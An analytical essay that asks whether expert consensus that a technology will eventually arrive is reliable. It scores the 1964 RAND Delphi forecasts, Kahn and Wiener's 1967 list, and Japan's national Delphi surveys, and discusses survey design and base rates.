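# Does expert agreement about where a technology is heading mean it will arrive?

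## The claim and what would test it

Technology forecasters try to predict which technologies people will build, and when. Governments and companies need these forecasts for decisions that run over decades, such as which power stations to order. No theory predicts inventions, so forecasters usually ask the people who know a field best. These experts often disagree by fifty years or more about when a technology will arrive, but few say it never will. Many people reason that since the experts disagree only about the date, the technology will arrive.

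Since at least the 1960s, experts have sometimes agreed that a technology will arrive but disagreed about when. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which describes an exercise at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, recorded this pattern for one technology. Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) show it too. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) charts the dates that 356 experts gave for human-level AI. It found no consensus on the date, but "large agreement in the overall picture", and warned that experts in a technology are not necessarily good at predicting its future.

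It is plausible that experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when. People who work on a technology are likely to notice if a law of nature forbids it, but they have little basis for guessing future budgets, elections and the order in which technical problems will be solved. Only the record of past predictions can show whether experts do better on the first question, and checking that record takes some care.

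### Three claims in one

"Agreement on direction" means here that most of the experts asked expect a technology to come eventually, whatever dates they give. "Timing" means the date, or spread of dates, that they give. The phrase "it is coming" blurs the two, and it also runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Progress is moving in a given direction.
2. The technology will arrive at some time.
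3. It will arrive within a period that matters to a particular decision.

Each can be true without the next. Batteries could store a little more energy per kilogram every year and still level off below what a long-haul airliner needs, so that electric long-haul airliners never arrive despite real progress. A new power source could arrive in 2300, too late for a ministry that must replace its coal plants by 2040.

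Arguments about AI show how easily people confuse the first two. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and holds that the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction. If those arguments are right, AI will improve itself more slowly than enthusiasts expect, and superintelligence (AI far beyond the ablest humans) will be more uneven and less powerful. A sceptic who accepts this still accepts that AI will keep progressing. But if the resulting systems stay too weak to meet the enthusiasts' definition of superintelligence, what they forecast will not have arrived.

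### The missing question

Suppose that ten experts are asked when some technology will arrive, and they name the years 2035, 2040, 2045, 2048, 2050, 2056, 2060, 2070, 2080 and 2090. The median, or middle answer, is 2053, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. The quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers, are 2045 and 2070. These answers don't show that all ten experts expect the technology, because nobody asked them for the chance that it will never arrive, and a person can name a year while privately doubting that it will.

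Say that each of them, if asked, would have put the chance of "never" at 30%. None of the ten dates changes. The forecast does:

$$P(\text{arrival by year } t) = p \times F(t)$$

$p$ is the chance that the technology ever arrives, and $F(t)$ is the chance that it has arrived by year $t$ if it ever does. The ten dates give a rough estimate of $F$. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance that the technology has arrived by 2053, when $F$ is one half, is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. That chance passes 50% only in the 2060s, and it reaches 70% by 2090 and stays there. If $p$ were below one half, it would never reach 50%. The dates alone are compatible with a $p$ of 0.95 or of 0.4, so anyone who concludes from them that the technology will arrive is tacitly assuming that $p$ is 1.

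In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) asked 170 respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could tick "never" instead of naming a year. Two did so at the 10% mark, seven at the 50% mark and 28, or 16.5%, at the 90% mark. A "never" at the 90% mark means that the respondent never expects to be 90% sure of such machines, which shows sizeable doubt but doesn't rule them out. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so the published median date for 90% probability, 2075, covers only the respondents who named a year.

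The median could have included the "never" answers, because it depends only on the order of the answers and "never" counts as the latest. A mean can't include them, and even a few very late answers raise it. In the same survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could answer as late as the year 5000 but no earlier than 2012.

The share of doubters can also be much larger. Müller and Bostrom report a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference that asked when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 41% were for "never" and 41% for "more than 50 years". The two polls can't be compared to measure a change of opinion, because the Dartmouth audience was different and the question more demanding. They do show that finding few doubters in one survey doesn't mean another survey will also find few.

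The way a survey is analysed can sometimes remove experts' doubt that a technology will ever arrive. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to them. This curve always rises towards a probability of 1, so it can represent a very late arrival but not the possibility that the technology never arrives. A researcher who gives a 20% chance within fifty years, and thinks the chance will never go much higher, is still assigned a curve that approaches 100%.

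### Delphi surveys

Much of the older evidence comes from Delphi surveys, which RAND researchers developed. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers summarise the answers, usually as a median and quartiles, and send the summary back, often with the reasons for unusual views. Members may then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats. Gordon and Helmer ran four rounds about two months apart. In an early round, the panel's median date for an even chance of "reliable weather forecasts" was 1975. A quarter of the panel chose a date before 1972, and a quarter chose one after 1988.

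Answers tend to converge over the rounds of a Delphi survey. For chemical control over heredity, the interquartile range narrowed from 51 years (1982 to 2033) to 20 (1990 to 2010). It is hard to say how much of that was learning. The organisers showed panel members the majority view and asked those who differed for their reasons, which makes agreeing easier than dissenting. They also reworded questions during the survey. For the wide use of personality-changing drugs, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, and Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture how far the more precise wording had narrowed the answers. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. At the least, agreement among fifteen people at the end of a Delphi survey is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the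 same view independently.

### What counts as arrival

Reliable weather forecasts have arrived for tomorrow's weather but not for the weather three weeks from now. The panel didn't specify how far ahead the forecasts must be reliable, so a scorer can choose to count the prediction as a hit or a miss.

Most disputes of this sort arise because "arrival" can mean three things: somebody demonstrates the technology, somebody sells a working product, or people use it widely. The RAND items mix all three, so a count of correct forecasts across the list combines different kinds of arrival. One item concerns the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting hereditary defects, another the "economically useful" desalination of sea water, and a third the "widespread use" of simple teaching machines.

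Whether a forecast was right can depend on what counts as arrival. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a blog post about old predictions, gives the example of the airship, which was first prototyped in the middle of the nineteenth century and mass-produced from shortly before the First World War. Someone who had forecast a demonstration or a product was right, but someone who had forecast that airships would change war and travel was wrong, because of problems such as wind drag and frame strength that were hard to foresee. Wide use also depends on what people want to do with an invention, which *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* treats as the main difficulty in forecasting. It also says that adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, slow, then fast, then slow again, so even a successful product may take a long time to become common.

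Experts' dates depend just as much on how arrival is defined. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when the same would hold for every occupation. The even-chance dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, but they suggest, among other possibilities, that some respondents read the occupations question as being about adoption anyway. If so, much of the 69-year gap reflects the difference between a technology being feasible and being adopted.

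### The ways a forecast can turn out

"Came true" and "did not come true" are too few boxes for the histories of real technologies.

| Outcome | What happened | Forecast of direction | Forecast of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | It came within the range of dates given | Right | Right |
| Late | It came after that range | Right | Wrong |
| By another route | A different technology did the job | Depends on whether the forecast named the job or the device | Depends on the same choice |
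| Built and then abandoned | It worked, and people stopped using it | Right for a demonstration or product, wrong for lasting wide use | Depends on the date of the first success |
| Not yet | It has not come but still could | Neither confirmed nor refuted | Wrong once the dates have passed |
| Given up | It has not come and serious work has stopped | Wrong for practical purposes | Wrong |

"By another route" can be hard to apply. For example, one item on the RAND automation list was newspapers and magazines sent by facsimile and printed in the home. News now reaches homes electronically, but most people read it on a screen. Assessors often mark such an item "partly realized", meaning that only some of what the forecast described has happened. They then have to decide whether to count it as a success, and readers can miss that decision in a table of results.

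"Not yet" and "given up" are even harder to tell apart, because the difference lies in what people are doing and not in the technology. A programme that closed for lack of money can reopen. How an assessor treats these cases has a large effect on the base rate, the share of comparable past forecasts that came true. For example, 100 old forecasts might include 50 that have come true, 20 that have been given up and 30 that are "not yet". The base rate is 50% if the assessor counts every "not yet" as a failure, 80% if the assessor assumes they will all come true, and 71% (50 out of 70) if the assessor leaves them out.

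### Two traps in testing the claim

Recalling technologies that experts once agreed on and checking which ones arrived is a poor test of the claim, because it misses most of the failures. Technologies that arrived are in people's houses and in history books, while most of those that never arrived left little behind. Suppose experts once agreed on 100 technologies and 40 arrived. A historian who recalls 36 of the 40 successes but only 6 of the 60 failures would calculate a success rate of 86% (36 of 42), when the true rate was 40%.

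Memory can also favor failures, since spectacular ones make good stories. People still joke about underwater cities and commuting by helicopter. In the discussion under *Futurism's Track Record*, people draw different conclusions from such material. The blogger's impression, after reading many old predictions, is that futurists were far more accurate about what would be feasible than about dates or which products would sell. One commenter, relying on a book about past predictions, replies that most predictions were wrong, no matter who made them. Another warns that anyone who doesn't choose predictions systematically may end up studying the people who were right, or those who were spectacularly wrong. That warning seems correct and applies to both impressions.

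When nobody has yet shown whether a technology is possible, the blogger also counts a shift in informed opinion towards thinking it feasible in favour of the people who predicted it early. This may be a sensible way to form a view about a single technology, but it is a circular test of whether expert agreement is reliable, because earlier experts are being judged by the opinions of later ones.

The second trap is that a forecast without a date can never be proved false. Philosophers of science know the same problem from claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses the example "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false, because a unicorn that isn't in one place might be in another. In the same way, a technology that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later. Its arrival would prove the forecast true, but decades without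 it can only lower a reasonable person's confidence. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes forecasters who respond to a prediction that hasn't come true with the "off-on-timing" defence, saying that the event will still happen eventually.

Undated forecasts also bias the statistics. If a scorer counts only forecasts that have been settled beyond doubt, successes will be counted as the technologies arrive, but failures will stay open forever. The measured success rate will then be close to 100%, however poor the experts were.

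To avoid both traps, we need a list of forecasts that were written down before the outcomes were known. Someone must later have scored every forecast on a fixed date, using a stated definition of arrival. Such a list includes the failures as well as the successes, and counts "not yet" as a separate category. It cannot show which inventions the experts failed to imagine, but that matters less here because the question concerns only technologies that experts did agree on.

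Even a written list has been through some selection. Gordon and Helmer asked their science panel for inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, which favoured things the panellists believed in. Their answers produced 49 items, and the panel soon reached a reasonable consensus on ten of them. The organisers chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions at their own discretion. Items on which experts stayed divided were therefore more likely to drop out, and a comparison between agreement and disagreement would need those items.

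## Two American lists of the 1960s and how they turned out

In the 1960s American forecasters published two long lists of technologies they expected, and most of the predicted dates have now passed. Gordon and Helmer compiled one from expert panels at RAND in 1963 and 1964. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had also worked at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published the other in 1967. The RAND study is more relevant to whether agreement about direction is reliable, because its organisers recorded separately whether a panel agreed that something would happen and whether it agreed on the date.

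### The RAND panels

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82. Thirty-five of these worked at RAND and seven more were RAND consultants, so just over half had ties to the institute. Engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians made up most of the group. The others included economists, social scientists and a few writers, including the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

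The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. On average, 14.5 people filled in each questionnaire. Many answered fewer than four rounds, and panelists could volunteer answers to another panel's questions. A median could therefore move between rounds because different people had answered, as well as because members had changed their minds. Gordon and Helmer conceded that estimates from less informed members had somewhat diluted the answers of the most competent.

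### Agreed on whether, divided on when

The third questionnaire for the science panel carried a note on how opinion stood on each item that the panel had not yet settled. Beside the chemical control of hereditary defects, Gordon and Helmer wrote: "Consensus that it will occur; disagreement as to when". They gave the same verdict, in the same words or nearly so, to six other items:

- controlled thermonuclear (fusion) power
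- control of regional weather at an acceptable cost
- a general biochemical immunization against bacterial and viral diseases
- commercial production of synthetic protein for food
- economically useful exploitation of sea water
- a reformed physical theory that would end the confusion between quantum theory and relativity

An eighth item, chemical control of ageing that would add fifty years to human life, got the same verdict, with the added comment that it would not come soon.

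Of the items in the RAND study, these eight come closest to the situation in question, where experts agree that something is coming but disagree about when. The verdicts here and in the table below are my own, as of December 2026, and another judge might classify one or two items differently.

Two of the eight have clearly arrived. Several Gulf states get much of their drinking water from the sea, and doctors can correct some inherited diseases by altering a patient's genes. The first approved trial of this, in 1990, treated a child with an immune deficiency, and in 2023 British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease. Two more have arrived in part. Shops sell protein from fungi grown in tanks, though some panellists had in mind protein built in the laboratory from its chemical parts. Physicists completed a much simpler theory of particles in the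 1970s but still can't reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. The other four have not arrived. No fusion power station supplies a grid, nobody controls regional weather, no single treatment immunizes people against infections in general, and no drug adds fifty years to life.

That is two clear arrivals out of eight after more than sixty years, or four if partial ones count. Eight items from one small panel are far too few to give a base rate. They were probably also harder than average, because the organisers had already set aside the items on which the panel agreed about timing. Still, gene therapy and fusion power received the same verdict, and someone reading the questionnaire in 1963 could not have told from it which would arrive.

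### Two items through the rounds

The organisers twice narrowed the heredity item, which looks like a success for the method. The second questionnaire asked about "chemical control over heredity", and the median answer was 1993. The third asked only about the feasibility of controlling hereditary *defects*, and the median moved to 2000, with quartiles of 1989 and 2015. The fourth asked about only *some* defects and added that feasibility need not mean acceptance. The median stayed at 2000, and the quartiles moved slightly closer together. Although each revision made the event easier to achieve, the median never moved earlier. The panel may have read the question narrowly from the start, or the members who joined later may have been more cautious.

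A minority thought the technique would take longer or never come. They reasoned that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo and could not reach it in the womb, so gestation outside the body would have to be developed first. The argument was sensible, but doctors found another method, in which they take cells from a patient's blood or bone marrow, alter the genes and put the cells back. A good reason to think one method won't work is weaker evidence against a technology when other methods may exist.

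The median date for the item on personality drugs moved much further, from 2050 to 1983, in only a few months. The original question concerned the "popular use of personality control drugs", and the organisers suspected that people were reading it in different ways. They first specified socially accepted, non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions. In the last round they excluded alcohol and asked about drugs taken to produce "specific changes in personality characteristics". They also told the panel that the majority expected this by 2000, and that a minority thought it would take fifty years or more because research had barely begun and the public would react badly. Pharmacologists can't have learned much in that time, so the change must have come from the wording, the feedback and the turnover of members.

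It seems fair to call this forecast "partly realized." Many people take antidepressants and stimulants, but doctors prescribe them to treat disorders, and few patients would say they take them to change their personality.

### How generous should a scorer be?

Gordon (2016), one of the study's organisers, looks back on it more favourably in *The Delphi Method*. He names thirteen forecasts that he considers on target, including desalination, organ transplants, automated translation, X-ray lasers and central data banks. He also names five big misses: fusion power, general immunization, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000.

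Gordon calls this a cursory review and doesn't give a success rate, but the original list allows a rough estimate. Gordon and Helmer arranged the science panel's 31 items by median date, and the first nineteen had medians no later than 2000. Those nineteen include all thirteen of Gordon's hits, three of his misses and three items he leaves out, which gives a success rate of thirteen in nineteen, or 68%.

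Some of the hits depend on a change of wording. Gordon credits the panel with "more reliable weather forecasts", but the original item was "reliable weather forecasts". Gordon also lists "psychotropic drugs", where the item was the widespread and socially accepted use of drugs to change personality, and "synthetic proteins", where the item was the economic feasibility of making them commercially for food. Without those three hits, the count is ten in nineteen, or 53%. Both counts include a technology even if it didn't arrive on time, and one of the ten, the contraceptive pill, had been on sale in the United States since 1960, before the panel met.

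Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, is generous with partial credit. One item was the breeding of intelligent animals for low-grade labour. Bauman grants that animals aren't doing housework, but points out that several militaries were already training marine mammals to detect mines in 1964. Training an animal is different from breeding a more intelligent one, and a forecast deserves little credit for something that already existed when it was made.

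### Did closer agreement go with arrival?

Gordon and Helmer printed exact medians and quartiles for nineteen items from the various panels, because they thought these developments might matter for future weapons. The table gives the fourteen that are easiest to score. The other five, none of which exists, are a treaty guaranteeing everyone an economic minimum, a crewed bombardment fleet in Earth orbit, another fleet circling the Sun, a military force on the Moon, and education by recording information directly on the brain.

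| Item | Median | Quartiles | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | On time |
| Global satellite communication | 1968 | 1967–1970 | On time |
| Crewed inspection of satellites in orbit | 1970 | 1970–1974 | Late |
| Contraceptive pill or other cheap, simple method | 1970 | 1970–1983 | Already on sale |
| Synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | 1970–1978 | On time |
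| Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Partly realized |
| Automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Partly realized |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Regional weather control | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
| General immunization | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| Rocket transport between any two points on Earth | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |
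| Brain-computer link that extends human intelligence | 2020 | 1990–never | Not yet |
| Intelligent animals bred for labour | 2020 | 2020–never | Given up |
| Control of gravity | 2063 | 2030–never | Not yet |

A few of these verdicts need explaining. The Soviet Union intercepted a target satellite in orbit in 1968. Shuttle astronauts caught and repaired a satellite in 1984, ten years after the upper quartile for crewed inspection. Controllers track airliners closely, but many small aircraft still fly outside their control. Companies let software set prices and order stock, but governments have not handed national planning to machines. The date for the brain-computer link comes from the science panel; the automation panel gave 2010, with quartiles of 1985 and 2600. Surgeons have since implanted devices that let paralysed people move a cursor by thought, but these restore a lost ability rather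 than extend intelligence.

At first sight, the items with closer agreement arrived more often. The quartiles were eight years apart or less on five items, and all five arrived at least in part. They were 13 to 20 years apart on another five. Of these, contraception arrived, automatic planning partly arrived, and fusion, weather control and general immunization did not.

But the items with narrow ranges were the ones with the nearest dates. Gordon and Helmer noticed that, across their whole study, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time from 1964 to the median. An item the panel expected in 1984, twenty years ahead, would typically have quartiles twenty years apart. By that standard, the 13-year range for contraception was unusually wide, since its median was only six years away. Regional weather control also had a 13-year range, but its median was 26 years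 away, so its range was half the usual width. Among the items in the table whose quartiles were both dates, weather control had the closest agreement relative to how far away its median was, and general immunization had the next closest, but neither has arrived.

So the apparent link between agreement and arrival comes mostly from how soon the items were expected. Engineers were usually already building or testing the items expected within ten years, which made their dates easier to predict and the items themselves more likely to arrive. Among the more distant items, closer agreement about the date did not predict which ones would arrive.

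The "never" answers look more informative. On eight of the nineteen items, at least a quarter of the panel answered "never" or gave no date, and none of those eight has arrived. This is suggestive at best, since the median dates for several of them are still in the future. The median for gravity control, for example, was 2063. Bauman attributes this forecast to one panellist, but a median of 2063 means that at least half of those who answered expected gravity control by that year, although physicists knew of no way to achieve it. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel hadn't rejected the idea outright.

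### The Moon base

Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' median forecasts into sketches of the world in 1984 and 2000. The 1984 sketch included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would also have landed on Mars, and workers on the Moon would be mining and manufacturing rocket propellant. Gordon and Helmer noted that the space panel differed "as to when (but not whether)" propellant would be made there. The panel's median date was 1990, and the quartiles were 1980 and 2020. A minority objected that carrying the equipment to the Moon would be prohibitively expensive.

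The quartile ranges were remarkably narrow for space events expected within fifteen years. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the firm timetable that their space specialists expected to keep. The specialists therefore agreed largely because they knew the same current plans. The plan to land astronauts on the Moon had money and political backing, and it succeeded in 1969. Plans for after the landing depended on later governments, which cut the budget.

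The expected date of the base then slipped. Gizmodo's *Moon Settlement by 2007 (1985)* cites a February 1985 report in the magazine *The Futurist* that NASA envisaged a permanent settlement by 2007. That was 22 years away, whereas the 1964 forecast had put the base at most twenty years away. The Los Angeles Times' *Many Technical Problems Burden Lunar Base Goal* reported in 1988 that a base early in the next century was an unofficial goal of the American space community, though scientists still had to work out how to shield its inhabitants from deadly radiation. In December 2026 nobody lives on the Moon. No law of nature rules out a base, so the right verdict is still "not yet", but the forecasters of 1964 and 1985 were all wrong about the date.

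### Two late arrivals

Other forecasts missed their dates but came true later. The panels expected automatic translating machines by 1984, and a scorer in 1990 would have marked that forecast as a failure. Free translation services reached the general public around the turn of the century, but they became good enough to rely on every day only in the 2010s, when engineers rebuilt them around neural networks. As of 2026, software translates fluently between dozens of languages.

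A machine that could pass an intelligence test took longer still. The automation panel first considered whether computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. Opinions diverged widely, and the upper quartile was "never". The organisers then replaced the question with one about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median became 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the last round they explained that comprehending a test meant only responding to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median dropped to 1990, and the quartiles narrowed to 1984 and 2000.

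Gordon and Helmer used this item to illustrate how clearer wording can produce better agreement. To a large extent, though, they had replaced the question with a more modest one, and the panelists who had answered "never" to the original may still have doubted it. On the revised question, the panel was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. AI systems could read such questions, including diagrams, and answer them at the level the panel described by the mid-2020s, about 25 years after the upper quartile of the panel's estimates.

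These two cases are the best argument for patience with old forecasts. They also show that experts can largely agree and still be wrong. By the final round, three quarters of the answers on the IQ item gave a date of 2000 or earlier, and all of those dates were too early.

Forecasters outside RAND were also optimistic about dates. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a follow-up to a 1969 Delphi forecast, in which researchers asked the contributors to review their own predictions. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many contributors had lost faith in the whole project.

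### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn helped found the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961, and in the mid-1960s he turned from nuclear strategy to the long-term future. He and Wiener drew on five years of the institute's work for *The Year 2000* (1967), which listed a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item on their list "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. One responsible opinion per item, endorsed by two authors, is much less than agreement among most experts in a field. The list therefore tests predictions that well-informed forecasters of the time found convincing, and it bears only indirectly on surveys, in which many specialists answer the same question.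 Its advantage is that Kahn and Wiener gave a deadline and outsiders have scored every item.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with backgrounds in science, industry and universities to judge the hundred forecasts independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true
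3. "Not yet": it might still happen but hasn't
4. "Oops": wrong
5. "What?": as in, what were they thinking?

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. Fewer than half of the forecasts met this standard. About 80% of those in computing and communication did, but none of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace, did better than about half. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computing equipment was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

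Averaging the ratings can produce odd results. If seven judges rate an item "okay" and one rates it "not yet", the average is 2.125 and the item fails. If four judges rate it "bingo" and four "not yet", the average is exactly 2 and it passes, though half the panel thinks it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, acknowledges that averaging such a scale is technically improper but doubts that it changes the overall picture much.

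An independent check supports Albright's low figure. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was surprised by it and graded the hundred items himself, using a strict standard. He found that 49% had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close. Hines had hoped for better because he and his colleagues had scored their own past forecasts at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Forecasters may grade their own work more leniently, as Gordon perhaps did with the RAND list.

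### Is 45% a good score?

Muehlhauser puts the share of accurate forecasts at about 45% but finds it hard to say how good that is, because nobody in 1967 asked a group of experts how likely each innovation was. Kahn and Wiener did very well if informed people would have given the average item a 20% chance, but poorly if they would have given it 80%. Direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, one of the best-rated forecasts, may have looked either obvious or bold to a communications engineer at the time.

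Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions that Americans had made in those fifty years and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. That is close to Kahn and Wiener's result, but the comparison is rough because the predictions were different and may have been easier or harder, so it can't replace the missing poll. Wise also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. If that holds more widely, better survey methods would not be enough to fix expert forecasts, because knowing a field well would add little to a person's ability to foresee its future.

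Vague wording also makes the forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser observes that Albright's judges agreed most about forecasts with a plain meaning, such as the satellite broadcasts, and least about loose ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". Almost any new exercise machine would satisfy that forecast, but a judge who expected something more remarkable could just as reasonably say it had not come true. An average rating in the middle of the scale may therefore mean that a technology partly arrived, or that the judges interpreted the forecast differently.

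The evidence is clearer that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They said they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which might excuse them. But after the hundred innovations they printed a shorter list of 25 "less likely" ones, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser takes this to mean odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Each of the hundred likelier innovations should then have had more than an 83% chance, so at least 83 of them should have come true, but only about 45 did. Muehlhauser calls this extreme overconfidence, worse than that of untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. He also considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" meant roughly 65% to 90%, and finds the forecasters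 overconfident on that one too.

The hundred predictions were not independent of one another, however. In the late 1990s, the economist John Kay reviewed a version of the list in *The future is not what it used to be* and argued that anyone who had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than came. If Kahn and Wiener assumed for dozens of items that this pace would continue, that one mistake could explain dozens of failures. The two lists may not have been independent of each other either. Kahn had worked at RAND, the lists appeared within three years of each other, and both included weather control and wealth from the oceans. Their shared failures probably reflect an outlook common to American forecasters of the 1960s, so they are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

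### What has come since 2000

Albright's judges had to count "not yet" against a forecast because Kahn and Wiener had set a deadline. To judge whether the forecasts had the direction right, we also need to know how many of those items have arrived since. Kay catalogued what hadn't happened by the late 1990s, and the verdicts that follow on those items are again my own.

At least two of the predicted technologies have clearly arrived, though about two decades late. Kay teased the forecasters for promising "relatively effective appetite and weight control". In 2021 American regulators approved the drug semaglutide for weight loss, and millions of people now take it or something similar. Kay also noted that cars still had petrol engines, although the list had included propulsion by storage battery. Carmakers now sell millions of battery cars every year.

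The forecast of missile defence has partly come true. Albright's judges put "inexpensive and reasonably effective" ground-based defence against ballistic missiles among the four worst forecasts of the hundred. Israeli and American systems have since shot down ballistic missiles in war, so "reasonably effective" is now defensible, at least against some missiles. But these systems are not inexpensive, since an interceptor can cost millions of dollars.

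Much of the rest looks no nearer. People do not hibernate for months, programme their dreams, live in undersea colonies or light their cities with artificial moons. Engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union tried using nuclear explosives for excavation, but both countries abandoned the work. Kay judged automated grocery stores technically feasible in the 1990s but thought that people didn't want them. Shoppers have since accepted self-service tills and online orders from partly automated warehouses, so that forecast, too, may be coming true in a different form.

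Hines's figures suggest that at most about three quarters of the list has now come true, assuming that every item he judged close by 2000 has since arrived and none of the others has. Some items did arrive late, such as semaglutide and battery cars, but Kay's catalogue contains many more that have made little or no progress, so the true share is probably between a half and three quarters.

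## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

In 1971 Japan's government began a series of surveys using RAND's Delphi method, and it has repeated them about every five years since. The organisers also assess how the older forecasts turned out. The two American lists each came from a single exercise, and most of the scoring came decades later. The first five Japanese surveys contain 4,320 forecasts, far more than both American lists combined, although many technologies appear in more than one survey.

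Panels of specialists write short statements, called topics, about developments that might occur over the next thirty years, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". A much larger group of experts then rates how important each topic is and estimates when it will happen. The experts answer in two rounds, and the organisers publish the median date. The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents, and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149 topics and 2,385 respondents.

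Most topics name a stage of development: scientists explain a mechanism, engineers develop a technique, firms put it to practical use, or people use it widely. Naming the stage avoids some of the arguments about what counts as arrival that make the RAND items hard to score.

### How much came true

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute of the Japanese science ministry, has run the surveys since the fifth. During the ninth, in 2009 and 2010, it had twelve expert panels judge each topic from the first five surveys as fully, partly or not realized. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics had been at least partly realized. Yokoo, who worked on the surveys at NISTEP, concludes that they have been reliable to some extent.

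Partial successes make up most of that 70%. The Institute for Future Technology, a Tokyo research body that has helped run the surveys, compiled assessors' ratings from about twenty years after each survey. The table combines the percentages in the institute's *Study about the Realization Rate of the Delphi Survey* with Yokoo's counts of topics.

| Survey | Topics | Year assessed | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
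|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

After twenty years, about 18% of all topics had fully come true, 53% had partly come true and 29% had not. The base rate is therefore about 18% if only full successes count, or 71% if partial successes count too.

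The share of fully realized topics also fell with every survey, from 28% to 10%. The institute points out that later surveys had more topics about explaining mechanisms and more about wide use, which depends on social conditions and is hard to judge, so assessors often rated those topics "partly realized". But the two kinds of topic together grew only from 20% of the first survey to 33% of the fifth. Even if none of them counted as fully realized, this growth would have lowered the rate only to about 23%.

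A bigger change was in how soon the experts expected developments to happen. They expected about 24% of the topics in the first survey in the near future, roughly within ten years, but fewer than 2% of those in the fifth. Yokoo found that topics with early dates came true more often, as they did on the RAND list. Japanese experts were forecasting developments that were further away, and probably had not become worse at forecasting.

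### The share that did not shrink

As a survey ages, more of its topics become fully realized, but according to Yokoo, about 30% remain unrealized, and that share does not fall with time. This finding matters more than any other in the Japanese record for whether agreement about direction is reliable. If every topic would eventually arrive and the experts had only been too optimistic about dates, the unrealized share should have kept falling. In 1989, 36% of the topics from the 1971 survey were unrealized. If these had kept arriving at the same rate as in the first twenty years, only about 13% would have remained by 2009.

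By the institute's figures, 71% of all topics had come true at least in part at the twenty-year assessments. When the panels judged all five surveys in 2009, four of them were five to twenty years past their twenty-year mark, yet the overall rate was still about 70%. Different people rated the topics each time, and the later raters may have been stricter, which could explain some of the stability. The 16% for the 1977 survey, far below the other four, suggests that standards did vary.

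If the finding is right, the extra decades mainly turned partial successes into full ones. Most of the topics that had not been even partly realized after twenty years still had not been after thirty or forty.

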